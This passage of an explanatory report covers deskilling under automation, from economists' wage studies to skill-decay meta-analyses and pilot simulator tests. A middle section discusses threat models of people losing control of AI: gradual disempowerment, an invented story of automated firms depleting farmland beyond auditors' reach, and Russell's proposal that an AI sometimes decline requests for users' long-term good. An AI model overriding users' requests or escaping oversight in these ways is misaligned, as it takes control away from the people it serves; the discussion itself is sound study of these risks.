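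Vocabulary is a rough guide to skill. Managers score oddly low for what they earn, because descriptions of their work use phrases like "prepare plans". The results for employment are also weaker than those for pay. Among jobs exposed to the automation of routine tasks, Autor and Thompson found the predicted effect on employment only after leaving out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically. One of the four was lathe and milling machine operators, Noble's machinists. According to the model, a job that loses its expert tasks should open up to more people, but the machinists' jobs mostly disappeared, which Autor and Thompson attribute to both automation and foreign trade.

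Automation can also lower the skill a job requires and later raise it. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) describes how Amazon's software first took most of the thinking out of warehouse work, which then employed huge numbers of people. The company now plans to have robots do much of the lifting, and the remaining jobs could become fewer, more technical and better paid.

### Thinking with tools

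A more philosophical argument is that it never made sense to measure people without their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, as long as he always has it with him, can easily consult it and trusts it.

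On this view, a fall in unaided performance may not be a loss. People who write things down remember fewer of them, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that memory back. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that AI can be another of those tools.

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved after AlphaGo.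 Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than new moves had been in the past.

Professionals play their tournament games without a computer, so this is a gain in unaided performance. Some of it may come from memorization. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where players can prepare, and among younger players. Still, the gain shows that people don't have to get worse at something once a machine does it better.

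But the Go studies are evidence about machines that teach people, rather than machines that replace them. A professional still has to choose every move in a match, and uses the program before and after to study which moves are best. The water-plant operator's controller chooses the dose for her, and if she never works out a dose herself first, she has nothing to compare the controller's with.

### How each side answers the other

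A follower of Braverman can accept almost everything in Autor and Thompson's tables and still ask who ended up with the skill. Half a million accounting clerks' jobs disappeared, while pay rose for the clerks who remained. Autor and Thompson concede that new expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose expertise became obsolete, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Kunst similarly found that the new skilled tasks in factories went to people with more schooling. If skill moves from the workshop to the office, the total may stay the same while most workshop workers lose out.

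Such a follower might also point out that Otto owns his notebook, whereas the water company owns the controller and can change it or lock the operator out of it. Kunst cites a study by Huang and Sharif of a Chinese door factory where experienced workers went on strike after the managers had automated much of the work. The workers discovered that the factory could run without them and went back, and each paid a fine of 100 yuan. The machines had weakened the workers' bargaining position, whether or not the managers had intended that.

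Those who think skill moves to other tasks can answer that Braverman counted the losses of people who already had a craft and ignored the people it had kept out. More than 900,000 additional Americans now work as inventory clerks, some of whom could not have got the job in 1980. Existing workers can also gain skill. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three colleagues which suggests that factories built in the United States during the Second World War helped local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs. Cost also explains most of what Braverman attributed to control, so there is no need to suppose that managers would remove skill even at a loss.

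On the evidence here, machines have removed a good deal of craft skill from factory jobs, but skill has not declined comparably across the economy. Much of the disagreement is over whether to measure the total skill in a country or the number of people who have it. Whether employers remove skill only to save money is still an open question, and it matters mainly for what would change their behaviour. An employer who only wants to save money would keep skilled workers if they became cheaper than the alternative.

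### The skill a supervisor still needs

Suppose the water company promotes its operator to look after the controllers at four plants. She now plans maintenance, reads trends and deals with suppliers, and her pay goes up. In Autor and Thompson's terms, her old job has lost an expert task and she has moved to a job with other expert tasks. In Braverman's terms, she has joined the people who plan. Neither account covers whether she can still dose by hand, which matters because the night shift will call her when silt coats a sensor.

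Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine takes over a task, the expertise it required is "no longer needed anywhere in the economy". This simplification is reasonable for explaining wages, because employers pay mostly for what people do on ordinary days. But it leaves out tasks that people must still do on the rare occasions when the machine doesn't. Braverman also gives little attention to such tasks, since he was interested in what workers lost and said much less about what employers might one day need from them. A study of wages would have missed the accountants whose firm replaced their software and then found that nobody could carry out the process without it.

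Babbage's principle also fails here, because once every plant has a controller, nobody sells good hand dosing by the hour. If the four plants need two hours of it a year, the company can't buy just those two hours, as Babbage would advise. It would also have to pay for all the practice in between.

Loom fixers, one of the trades in Kunst's records, have this kind of job. Weavers tend the looms and report faults to a loom fixer, who runs the loom by hand to check its movements and then repairs it. In 1953 loom fixers earned roughly 27% more than weavers, but by 2008 they earned only about 2% more. This suggests that a young weaver had much less reason to learn to repair looms, though it does not show that fixers had become worse at it.

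## The view that enfeeblement threatens human control

A weaver who never learned to repair looms can call a loom fixer. Some writers on AI worry about a future in which nobody in any trade has a human expert to call, because machines do the work and people stopped learning it long ago. This could happen even if the machines had always followed instructions.

### From Forster to Russell

The best-known early version of this worry is E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. The Machine's designers left full directions, but they died long ago, and each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them. People serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and nobody understands the whole of it.

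The Machine breaks down slowly. Gasping noises spoil the music and the bath water begins to stink. People complain to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which carries out repairs, and then get used to each fault. When their beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, and nobody can mend it. People cannot leave, because the authorities have abolished the respirators they would need outside. Hardly anyone had objected, since going outside seemed pointless.

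In 1951 Alan Turing warned that machines would outstrip people and take control, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that it would be hard to give a machine the purpose its makers really wanted. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, mentions both warnings. The danger in Forster's story is different, because his Machine gives people what they ask for until it breaks. Russell returned to the story at the end of *Human Compatible* (2019), which is mostly about machines with the wrong goals. He thinks that people could solve that problem and still end up like Forster's characters.

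### The argument in five premises

With some additions from later writers, Russell's argument has five premises:

1. Civilisation survives because each generation teaches the next how to run it.
2. People do much of this learning because somebody has to do the work, so machines that can do the work remove the main incentive to learn it.
3. Each decision to hand over a task, or not to learn it, is reasonable for the person who makes it.
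4. Past some point, people can no longer judge what the machines do, repair them or take the work back.
5. All of this can happen with machines that do exactly what people ask.

If these are true, a society could lose control of its machines although nobody had made an obvious mistake.

Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have lived and that together they have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. Writing helped preserve knowledge, but someone still had to understand it before it could be used, so civilisation has always needed new people to learn it. Machines that can apply knowledge by themselves change this, because the work can continue even when nobody in the next generation understands it.

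In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell argued that schools give grades and academies give Nobel prizes mostly because societies have needed competent people. Once societies no longer need them, this system of rewards for learning might decay very quickly. He doubts that natural curiosity would replace it, because children who grow up in the wild learn to survive but do not learn physics.

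People choose hobbies they enjoy, so a country that relied on hobbies to preserve skills could have many people who can bake but almost none who understand sewage engineering. This could happen even though people learn many things they don't need, and professional Go players improved after a machine had beaten them.

Firms and students can also stop investing in a skill before machines can do the work well, because they expect machines to take it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who thinks software will soon design water plants has a reason to choose another course, even if the software arrives ten years late.

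The premise about reasonable decisions describes what Russell calls a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share because each gains by neglecting it. Suppose one more person in a country of 50 million could learn to dose water by hand for $10,000, which would cut the country's expected losses from a controller failure by $50,000. The country would gain $40,000 overall, but her own share of the benefit would be a tenth of a cent. Unless someone pays her, she will sensibly do something else, and so will everyone in her position. An employer or a government could prevent the loss of skill by paying people to learn, but people cannot prevent it just by each making sensible choices for themselves.

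People can pass the point of no return even if the machine doesn't resist being switched off. As at the water plants, they may have an off switch but depend on the machine too much to use it. Critch and Krueger give the example of a system that runs food distribution. Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of certain ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

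Critch and Russell also tell a story about automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing that come to trade mainly with each other. Goods get cheaper and most people live better. Later the companies begin to use up farmland and drinking water, but auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and everyone relies on them for basic needs. In the best ending, people shut the companies down and then endure decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it illustrates how people could lose the ability to judge a system and the ability to stop it at about the same time.

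### Machines that do as people ask

Russell thinks a well-designed machine would not let people become helpless. It would consider their long-term wish to stay capable and would sometimes decline to help, like a parent who makes a child tie her own shoelaces. But effort is tiring, Russell wrote in 2022, so people may build machines that help slightly more than they would if they were properly concerned for human vigour. In his version, enfeeblement comes from machines that give people what they ask for today at the expense of what they would want in the long run.

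In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) makes the stronger claim that people would lose their autonomy even to an AI that acted in their best interests. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. If the AI always chooses better, anyone who overrules it gets a worse result, and after a while deciding for oneself seems foolish. Krook also holds that nothing can compensate for the loss of autonomy. But if so, an AI that acted in people's best interests would surely leave them many decisions, including some they would get wrong. Russell's version avoids this difficulty.

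Much AI safety research aims to make an AI system serve its user dependably. Critch and Krueger warn that success in this research could itself lead to enfeeblement, because people would hand over more of their mental and physical work to systems they could rely on.

### Weaker judgement and dangerous technologies

Critch and Krueger worry more about how well people would handle dangerous technologies than about whether they could restart a power grid. Each generation inherits such technologies from the last, and needs people and institutions that can make good decisions about them. If their judgement weakened, they might fail to notice that an AI system had become too powerful to stop, or that its goals differed from theirs. They might even release such a system by accident. Critch and Krueger think weaker judgement could also increase risks unrelated to AI.

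On this view, even a fairly small decline in general judgement could be serious. Most people could still do their jobs, but they might make slightly worse decisions where there is no room for error. However, most research on deskilling concerns particular skills, not general judgement. A water operator who has forgotten how to use the beakers may be as good as ever at weighing evidence or choosing whom to vote for.

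Critch and Krueger want societies to agree on measures of ability and keep tracking them, so that a general decline is caught early. Their list includes literacy, numeracy, attention span, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They acknowledge that existing research on the effects of the internet and other media is mostly observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to base policy on. If heavy users of a technology have shorter attention spans, the technology may have shortened them, or people with short attention spans may like it more.

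Regular testing would still be useful as a warning, but it would miss the kind of loss that worries Russell, which can happen even among people who are numerate. To detect that loss, a government would need to count how many people can do each essential task unaided and how many of them can teach it.

### Losing influence while keeping the skill

The workers who went on strike at the Chinese door factory still knew how to make doors, but they lost because the factory could run without them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen to citizens in general, and they call this gradual disempowerment.

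The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot function without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and its police can refuse to carry out an order. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things people want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

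If AI takes over the work people do, they would no longer be needed. Their deliberate influence over the economy and government would probably weaken too, since people without wages have less to spend and a government that doesn't need its citizens has less to fear from ignoring them. The economy could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the "rentier state", whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to have less say. One exception is Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not need people for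 that work.

As a remedy, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would help people as consumers but make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much authority AI systems acquire and strengthening democratic institutions, but say that nobody has a convincing plan.

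Training would reduce Russell's danger much more than this one. If every water plant kept two people who could dose by hand, towns would be safer when a controller failed. But those operators would gain little bargaining power from a skill the company hardly ever needed. People could also become enfeebled in Russell's sense and keep their influence for some time, if the law gave them the final say and the machines obeyed it.

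Still, each loss makes the other more likely. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have paid for mass education partly because they needed educated workers and soldiers. If that need disappears, states have one less reason to teach people the skills they would need to take the work back. People without useful skills also have less to bargain with.

### The capacity to care and commit

Rousse thinks that Russell has misidentified what is most at risk. In Rousse's account, caring about something depends on skills that people have to practise, so it is more than a feeling. People have to be open to noticing that something matters. They must be able to turn a vague unease into words that others can act on, as happened when women began to use the phrase "sexual harassment". They need the nerve to commit to a person or a project without knowing how it will turn out. They also have to work with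 others by making requests and promises and holding each other to them.

AI could take away practice in all of these. Someone whose assistant drafts her letters may skip the stage where she would have worked out what she thought. If a system always recommends the safest option, she gets little practice in taking a risk and standing by it.

This matters for human control as well as for whether life is worth living. Suppose people in the water trade no longer know how to do the beaker test, but an AI tutor could teach them. Someone would still have to decide that the skill is worth several dull months of practice, and persuade colleagues to join in, without proof that they will ever need it. People who were out of the habit of making such commitments might never start.

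Rousse's account is philosophical and does not measure whether AI has these effects. AI could also have the opposite effect, since someone with less paperwork may have more time for the people and causes she cares about. Rousse is also closer to Russell than the criticism suggests. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell described a human race without purpose as a disaster in its own right and mentioned it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

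### Objections and replies

Forster treats it as a sign of decay that nobody understands the whole Machine, but the same is true of a modern city. A surgeon, for example, cannot make the steel for a scalpel. If civilisation already depends on people who each know only a part of what is needed and could not manage alone, it is hard to see what is new about depending on machines.

The reply is that people now cover each other's gaps in knowledge. The surgeon relies on steelworkers who know their trade and can train others. The objection therefore works against Forster's description but not against Russell's argument, which depends on whether people's combined knowledge is still enough.

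A second objection is that no knowledge is lost, because it is stored in texts and in the machines themselves. Russell's point about paper answers the part about texts, and Forster's characters had full directions too. But unlike a manual, an AI system can teach by setting exercises, answering questions and correcting mistakes, so people could perhaps let a skill go and relearn it when they needed it.

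That might work well if people had plenty of warning and the machines were working. It would work badly in an emergency, when a town cannot wait months for its operators to learn. In Forster's story, the authorities ask the people of Sumatra to study the workings of a power station in France only after it has started to fail. The tutor might also not be working, or might be the system that people had come to distrust. The strength of this objection depends on how fast people can rebuild a skill, and on whether they can do so without the machine that replaced it.

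Some people would say that a sufficiently reliable machine needs no human backup. Few drivers keep a horse in case the car breaks down, and Bainbridge herself accepted that some automatic systems can do without a practised operator. One answer is that machines of the same kind can fail together, as the water controllers might if they all installed the same faulty update. But the best protection against that could be a second controller of a different design, which would not lose its skill through lack of practice as an operator does.

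A better answer is that reliability only means that a machine keeps doing what its designers intended, and people may later want something else. For example, a town might decide to take less water from its river in summer to protect the fish. Somebody would then have to be able to tell whether the plant could cope and whether the controller had made the change. The town could ask another AI system, but it would need some reason to believe the answer. Reliable machines therefore weaken the case for keeping people who can repair them more than the case for keeping people who can judge what they are doing.

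The last objection is that people may prefer ease and are entitled to it. Krook replies by comparing them to the "happy slave" that defenders of American slavery described. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The comparison doesn't really answer the objection, because slave owners held people by force, whereas the objection is about people who choose an easy life and may be right that they enjoy it.

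A better reply is that people who choose ease also choose it for their grandchildren, who may want to run their own affairs and find that nobody can teach them how. Another is that someone who skips her training has not chosen a world where everyone does, since she may have been counting on others to keep the skill. Neither reply rules out a society openly deciding to give up certain skills, provided it could still reverse the decision.

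Russell's own remedy runs into the same objection. He calls for a cultural movement to make people value ability and independence, a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He admits that this would mean reshaping people's preferences worldwide, and suggests that superintelligent machines might have to help. People who already want an easy life might reasonably ask what right anyone has to change their preferences. A society that needed machines to teach it independence would also be starting from a weak position, because it would already depend on them.

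### Which premises evidence can test

Hardly anyone disputes that people have kept civilisation going by teaching it to their children. Whether they would stop learning once machines could do the work is an empirical question. Researchers can study it on a small scale by measuring what newcomers can do unaided and tracking which courses and apprenticeships lose students. Whether employers and governments will pay for skills that individuals have no reason to acquire is also an empirical question. Economists have modelled how a society's shared knowledge could collapse if too few people add to it.

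Whether there is a point of no return is also an empirical question, but a much harder one to test. A company can switch off a controller for a day to see whether its staff cope, but nobody can do that with a whole civilisation. Economic models in which adoption is hard to reverse can only show that such a point might exist.

The premise that people can become enfeebled even when machines obey them is a claim about what is possible, so one coherent example is enough to support it. The imaginary water trade is one, since every controller could work as intended for decades while the operators' skill disappeared. How likely this is depends on how people design machines and what they ask the machines to do. Studies of pilots or doctors cannot settle whether a comfortable life under machines that people no longer understood would be bad, because that is a question of values.

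## Which skills fade without use, and how fast

How well a town would cope without its water controller depends partly on how much its operators have forgotten. Psychologists measure skill decay by training people on a task, testing them, and testing them again after a period without practice. Most of these experiments use beginners in a laboratory and don't involve automation, so they are an imperfect guide to experienced workers. But they control how long people go without practice, which studies of people at work seldom do.

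### Losses over weeks and months

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 52 articles of this kind. After dropping 11 extreme results they had 178, from 8,719 people. They expressed each result as an effect size:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.

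For gaps of more than a year, the average effect size was −1.27, a drop of 1.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a trainee who ranked in the middle of a group of 100 on the last day of training would fall to a score that beat only about ten of the group's last-day scores.

Arthur and colleagues wrote that after a year trainees performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but they mistook a rank for a score. If the trainees had averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of −1.27 would lower the average to about 67, or 84% of what it was. With a standard deviation of 2, the average would fall only to about 77.5, although the change in rank would be the same. An effect size therefore doesn't show whether someone can still do the job.

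The losses were larger after a week than after two months, probably because researchers used different tasks for short gaps and long ones. Some early experiments had participants memorise nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period, but included only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation or flying. The table compares the two sets of effect sizes, with the number of results in brackets.

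| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, accuracy on skills with a physical component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91, including gaps under a day) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
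| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In Tatel's version, people lost little in the first week and a lot after six months, but the figures for long gaps come from very few studies. Wang (2010) pooled 111 results in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* and found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, and no clear straight-line relationship between loss and time.

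Tatel then added the research published since 1998, bringing the total to 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice, and speed by about 0.06. Even in this larger collection, nearly half the gaps in practice were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

### Physical and mental tasks

Across gaps of all lengths, Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions. In the line of 100 trainees, the average person would end up ahead of about 23 others on a physical task and 12 or 13 on a cognitive one.

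The difference between speed and accuracy was larger. People lost 0.32 standard deviations in speed and 1.00 in accuracy. Part of this gap may reflect the difference between physical and cognitive tasks, because about two-thirds of the accuracy results came from cognitive tasks, compared with fewer than half of the speed results. In Tatel's data on physical skills, the monthly losses of speed and accuracy were close enough that the difference could be chance.

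Speed and accuracy are also hard to separate, because people can trade one for the other. An operator who feels rusty may take twice as long over the beakers and still find the right dose. A trainer who checked only the dose would conclude that she had lost no skill, but the extra time could matter when the river is rising.

Older reviews held that people forget fixed sequences, such as a pre-flight check, faster than continuous tasks, such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but suspected this was because their continuous tasks were more often cognitive. Tatel found that fixed sequences faded faster on only one of three kinds of score. Many jobs contain both kinds of task, so the distinction may not help much in predicting what a worker will forget.

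### Training that lasts

Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to do a task without a mistake, and her instructor has her do five more, that is 50% overlearning. The extra attempts make the task more automatic, so she has to think less about each step. In a 1982 experiment by Schendel and Hagman, soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun later forgot less of the procedure. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit across many tasks.

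Arthur and colleagues found that overlearning had only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included any information about it, and the amount of overlearning varied little. They also questioned whether one perfect attempt means someone has mastered a task. People keep getting faster and more confident long after they stop making mistakes, so much of what researchers call overlearning may be ordinary learning that most courses leave out.

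Spacing out practice also helps. People usually remember more from three one-hour sessions on different days than from one three-hour session, probably because after each break they have to recall the steps instead of repeating what they did a minute earlier. The spacing effect is one of the best-established findings about memory, but Arthur and colleagues did not test it in their pooled studies.

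Tatel found some evidence that people keep their accuracy better on tasks with more separate parts. Perhaps such tasks take more effort to learn, and the effort helps people remember them. But the tasks with more parts were also more often real ones, such as medical procedures, while the simple ones were more often laboratory exercises. People also kept their accuracy better on real tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the number of parts or the realism matters.

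Arthur and colleagues found the largest difference between people who were later tested in the same conditions as their training, who lost 0.94 standard deviations, and people tested in different conditions, who lost 2.07. Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a water operator who practises only in a calm training room may do much worse at the plant during a storm.

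### Why relearning is faster

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists found that people who had lost a physical skill needed far fewer attempts to relearn it than to learn it the first time. Tatel compares this to getting back on a bicycle after many years, when the rider wobbles at first but soon rides smoothly.

A test after a long gap measures what people can do immediately, but they may remember more than they can yet use. They probably still know what a good result looks like and which mistakes to avoid, so they can correct themselves without an instructor. For example, a water operator who gets the first row of beakers wrong may recognise the problem and get the third row right.

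Skill decay is hard to measure because people relearn during the test. If a golfer misses her first putt by two feet and sinks the next nine, the miss barely affects her average. Tatel used the first attempt where possible, but many researchers had reported only an average, so the true losses may be larger than the estimates. When a person has to take over from a machine, the first attempt may matter most. Someone giving resuscitation, for example, can't use the first few minutes to warm up.

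### A retention formula

A simple way to estimate how much of a skill remains is to assume that people lose the same fraction of it every month:

R = (1 − r)^t

R is the share of the training gain that remains, r is the fraction lost each month, and t is the number of months without practice. The training gain is someone's score at the end of training minus her score before it.

Someone who loses 10% of what remains of a gain in skill each month has 0.9^6, or about 53%, of it left after six months, and half left after about six and a half. At 5% a month, 0.95^6, or about 74%, is left after six months, and half after about thirteen and a half. These rates are close to the estimates in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's research, where people lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13.

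Tatel fitted straight lines to the data instead of a curve, which matters for long gaps. The table compares the share of the training gain that remains under the formula and under the straight lines in Tatel's dissertation.

| Months without practice | Formula, 10% a month | Tatel's line for accuracy | Formula, 5% a month | Tatel's line for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% | 86% | 83% |
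| 6 | 53% | 52% | 74% | 72% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 54% | 52% |
| 24 | 8% | None | 29% | 12% |

The two methods agree fairly well for the first six months. After that they diverge, and too few studies cover long gaps to show which is right. Tatel rejected a curve that fit the accuracy data better because it implied that skills would at some point improve without practice.

Accuracy also loses half its gain sooner than speed, mainly because the gain was smaller to begin with. Training improved people's accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations and their speed by 1.89, and both then declined by similar amounts each month.

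A company could use the formula to plan refresher training. If its operators must keep at least 70% of the skill they gained in training, they need a refresher after a little over three months at the faster rate, or about seven months at the slower one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses similar arithmetic for an organisation that plans to retrain people only once a problem appears. If the organisation loses 10% of its ability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, it must start with about 37% more ability than it needs.

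These rates are averages over very different tasks, and they probably exaggerate the loss for an experienced worker, who has had far more practice than any trainee in a laboratory. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier training in a skill retained more of it than newcomers who had reached the same score. The formula also treats a skill as one thing, although someone may keep one part of it and lose another.

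### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Some parts of the skill of flying fade faster than others. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

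Airline pilots with modern automation fly regularly but leave much of the work to the machine. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All 16 had learned to fly by hand from basic instruments, but only two said they still sometimes practised it.

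Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing at an airport unfamiliar to most of them. They used the autopilot for part of the session and flew by hand in other parts, either following the flight director's guidance or using only the basic instruments. A second pilot carried out instructions but gave no advice.

The pilots' hand flying held up reasonably well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest problem came during the aborted landing, when they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases while following the flight director with automatic thrust, but in only 2 of 32 with neither aid. The extra automation seems to have confused them more than flying by hand did.

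They had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map. Almost all of them could still tune the old radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to begin a descent after reading the altitude from the chart and saying it aloud. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a navigation error.

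Casner and colleagues also secretly switched off the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots noticed almost every failure but often did little in response. When the altimeter began to lag, five of the 16 did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading became wrong, as some had on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

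It is less clear that these pilots had lost a skill. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them, and some may never have been good at diagnosing strange readings. Three said they had little training in it when they learned to fly. Trust in the instruments may also explain some of the errors, since a pilot who follows a faulty altimeter may still be able to read the other one. Pilots who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

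About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed indicator failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they actively follow what the computer is doing. If so, that would help airlines, because having pilots follow the computer is easier than having them switch it off. But the study had only 16 pilots and didn't experiment on attention, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots pay less attention.

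### Recent practice and precise flying

Other studies have found more decay in hand flying. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, but had made only about three landings in the past month, compared with about seventeen for the first officers. The autopilot failed near the end of a simulated night flight, and the pilots had to follow a radio beam down to the runway by hand.

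Seven of the 27 captains exceeded the limit that pilots must stay within to keep their licences, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' average error was more than twice that of the first officers. The captains were also about twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot show that lack of practice was the cause.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a similar approach. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted the pilots' precision better than their total experience or the time since flight school. This makes age and long-past training less likely explanations for the captains' results, and it means a captain with 15,000 hours may fly a less precise approach than a first officer with 3,000.

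Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar result in *The Relationship between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots* (2010), where pilots' handling in a simulator was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and colleagues report that, in Ebbatson's earlier research, flying in the previous few weeks mattered more than total career hours.

These findings seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found hand flying mostly intact. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured hand flying. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as drifting so far off course that the needle on the display reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues recorded the aircraft's path throughout the approach. The captains' largest drift to the right averaged 0.65 of a dot on the display, and the first officers' averaged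 0.30. Both are within the legal limit of one dot, so counting only large errors would have missed the difference.

The researchers also chose their pilots differently. Casner and colleagues used volunteers, who may have been more confident in their flying than pilots in general, while Haslbeck and colleagues had the airline assign nearly all of theirs. Only two of Casner's 16 pilots practised flying on basic instruments, so there was little chance of detecting any benefit from that practice.

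The studies suggest that airline pilots who rarely fly by hand can still control the aircraft, but less precisely. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators first lose the finer judgement of how much to adjust and when. On an ordinary approach the lost precision may not matter, but it leaves less margin in gusty wind or when something else has gone wrong.

Pilots may not notice that their skills have faded. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five manoeuvres was below the American standard for an airline pilot's certificate. *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006) found weaker manual skills among pilots who were more inclined to use automation. Automation may have weakened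 their skills, or weaker pilots, like the captain in the 1994 crash near Columbus, may have preferred to use it.

### Plant operators and technicians

Researchers have paid much less attention to industrial plant operators, although Bainbridge's argument began with them. In a 1982 paper, Rigg, Gray and colleagues listed chemical operators, along with astronauts and army riflemen, among the groups whose procedural skills decay without practice. They noted that the loss is significant within a few weeks for many tasks. But few studies have retested working plant operators after a known period without practice, so any estimate of how fast their skills fade has to rely on data from other occupations.

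Military technicians are probably the closest comparison. Arthur and colleagues describe a study by Hall and colleagues of sailors who took self-paced courses in basic electricity and electronics until they mastered the material. On a retest 18 to 34 days later, the more able sailors had retained significantly more than the less able ones. A company that sets one refresher date for everyone may therefore retrain some staff too late. Tatel cites research on tank crews, who got worse at operating guns and missile launchers when they did not practise. Simple refresher exercises often did not restore the skill, so not every skill comes back as easily as riding a bicycle.

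Emergency skills can fade badly because people seldom use them. In a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues, which Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying.

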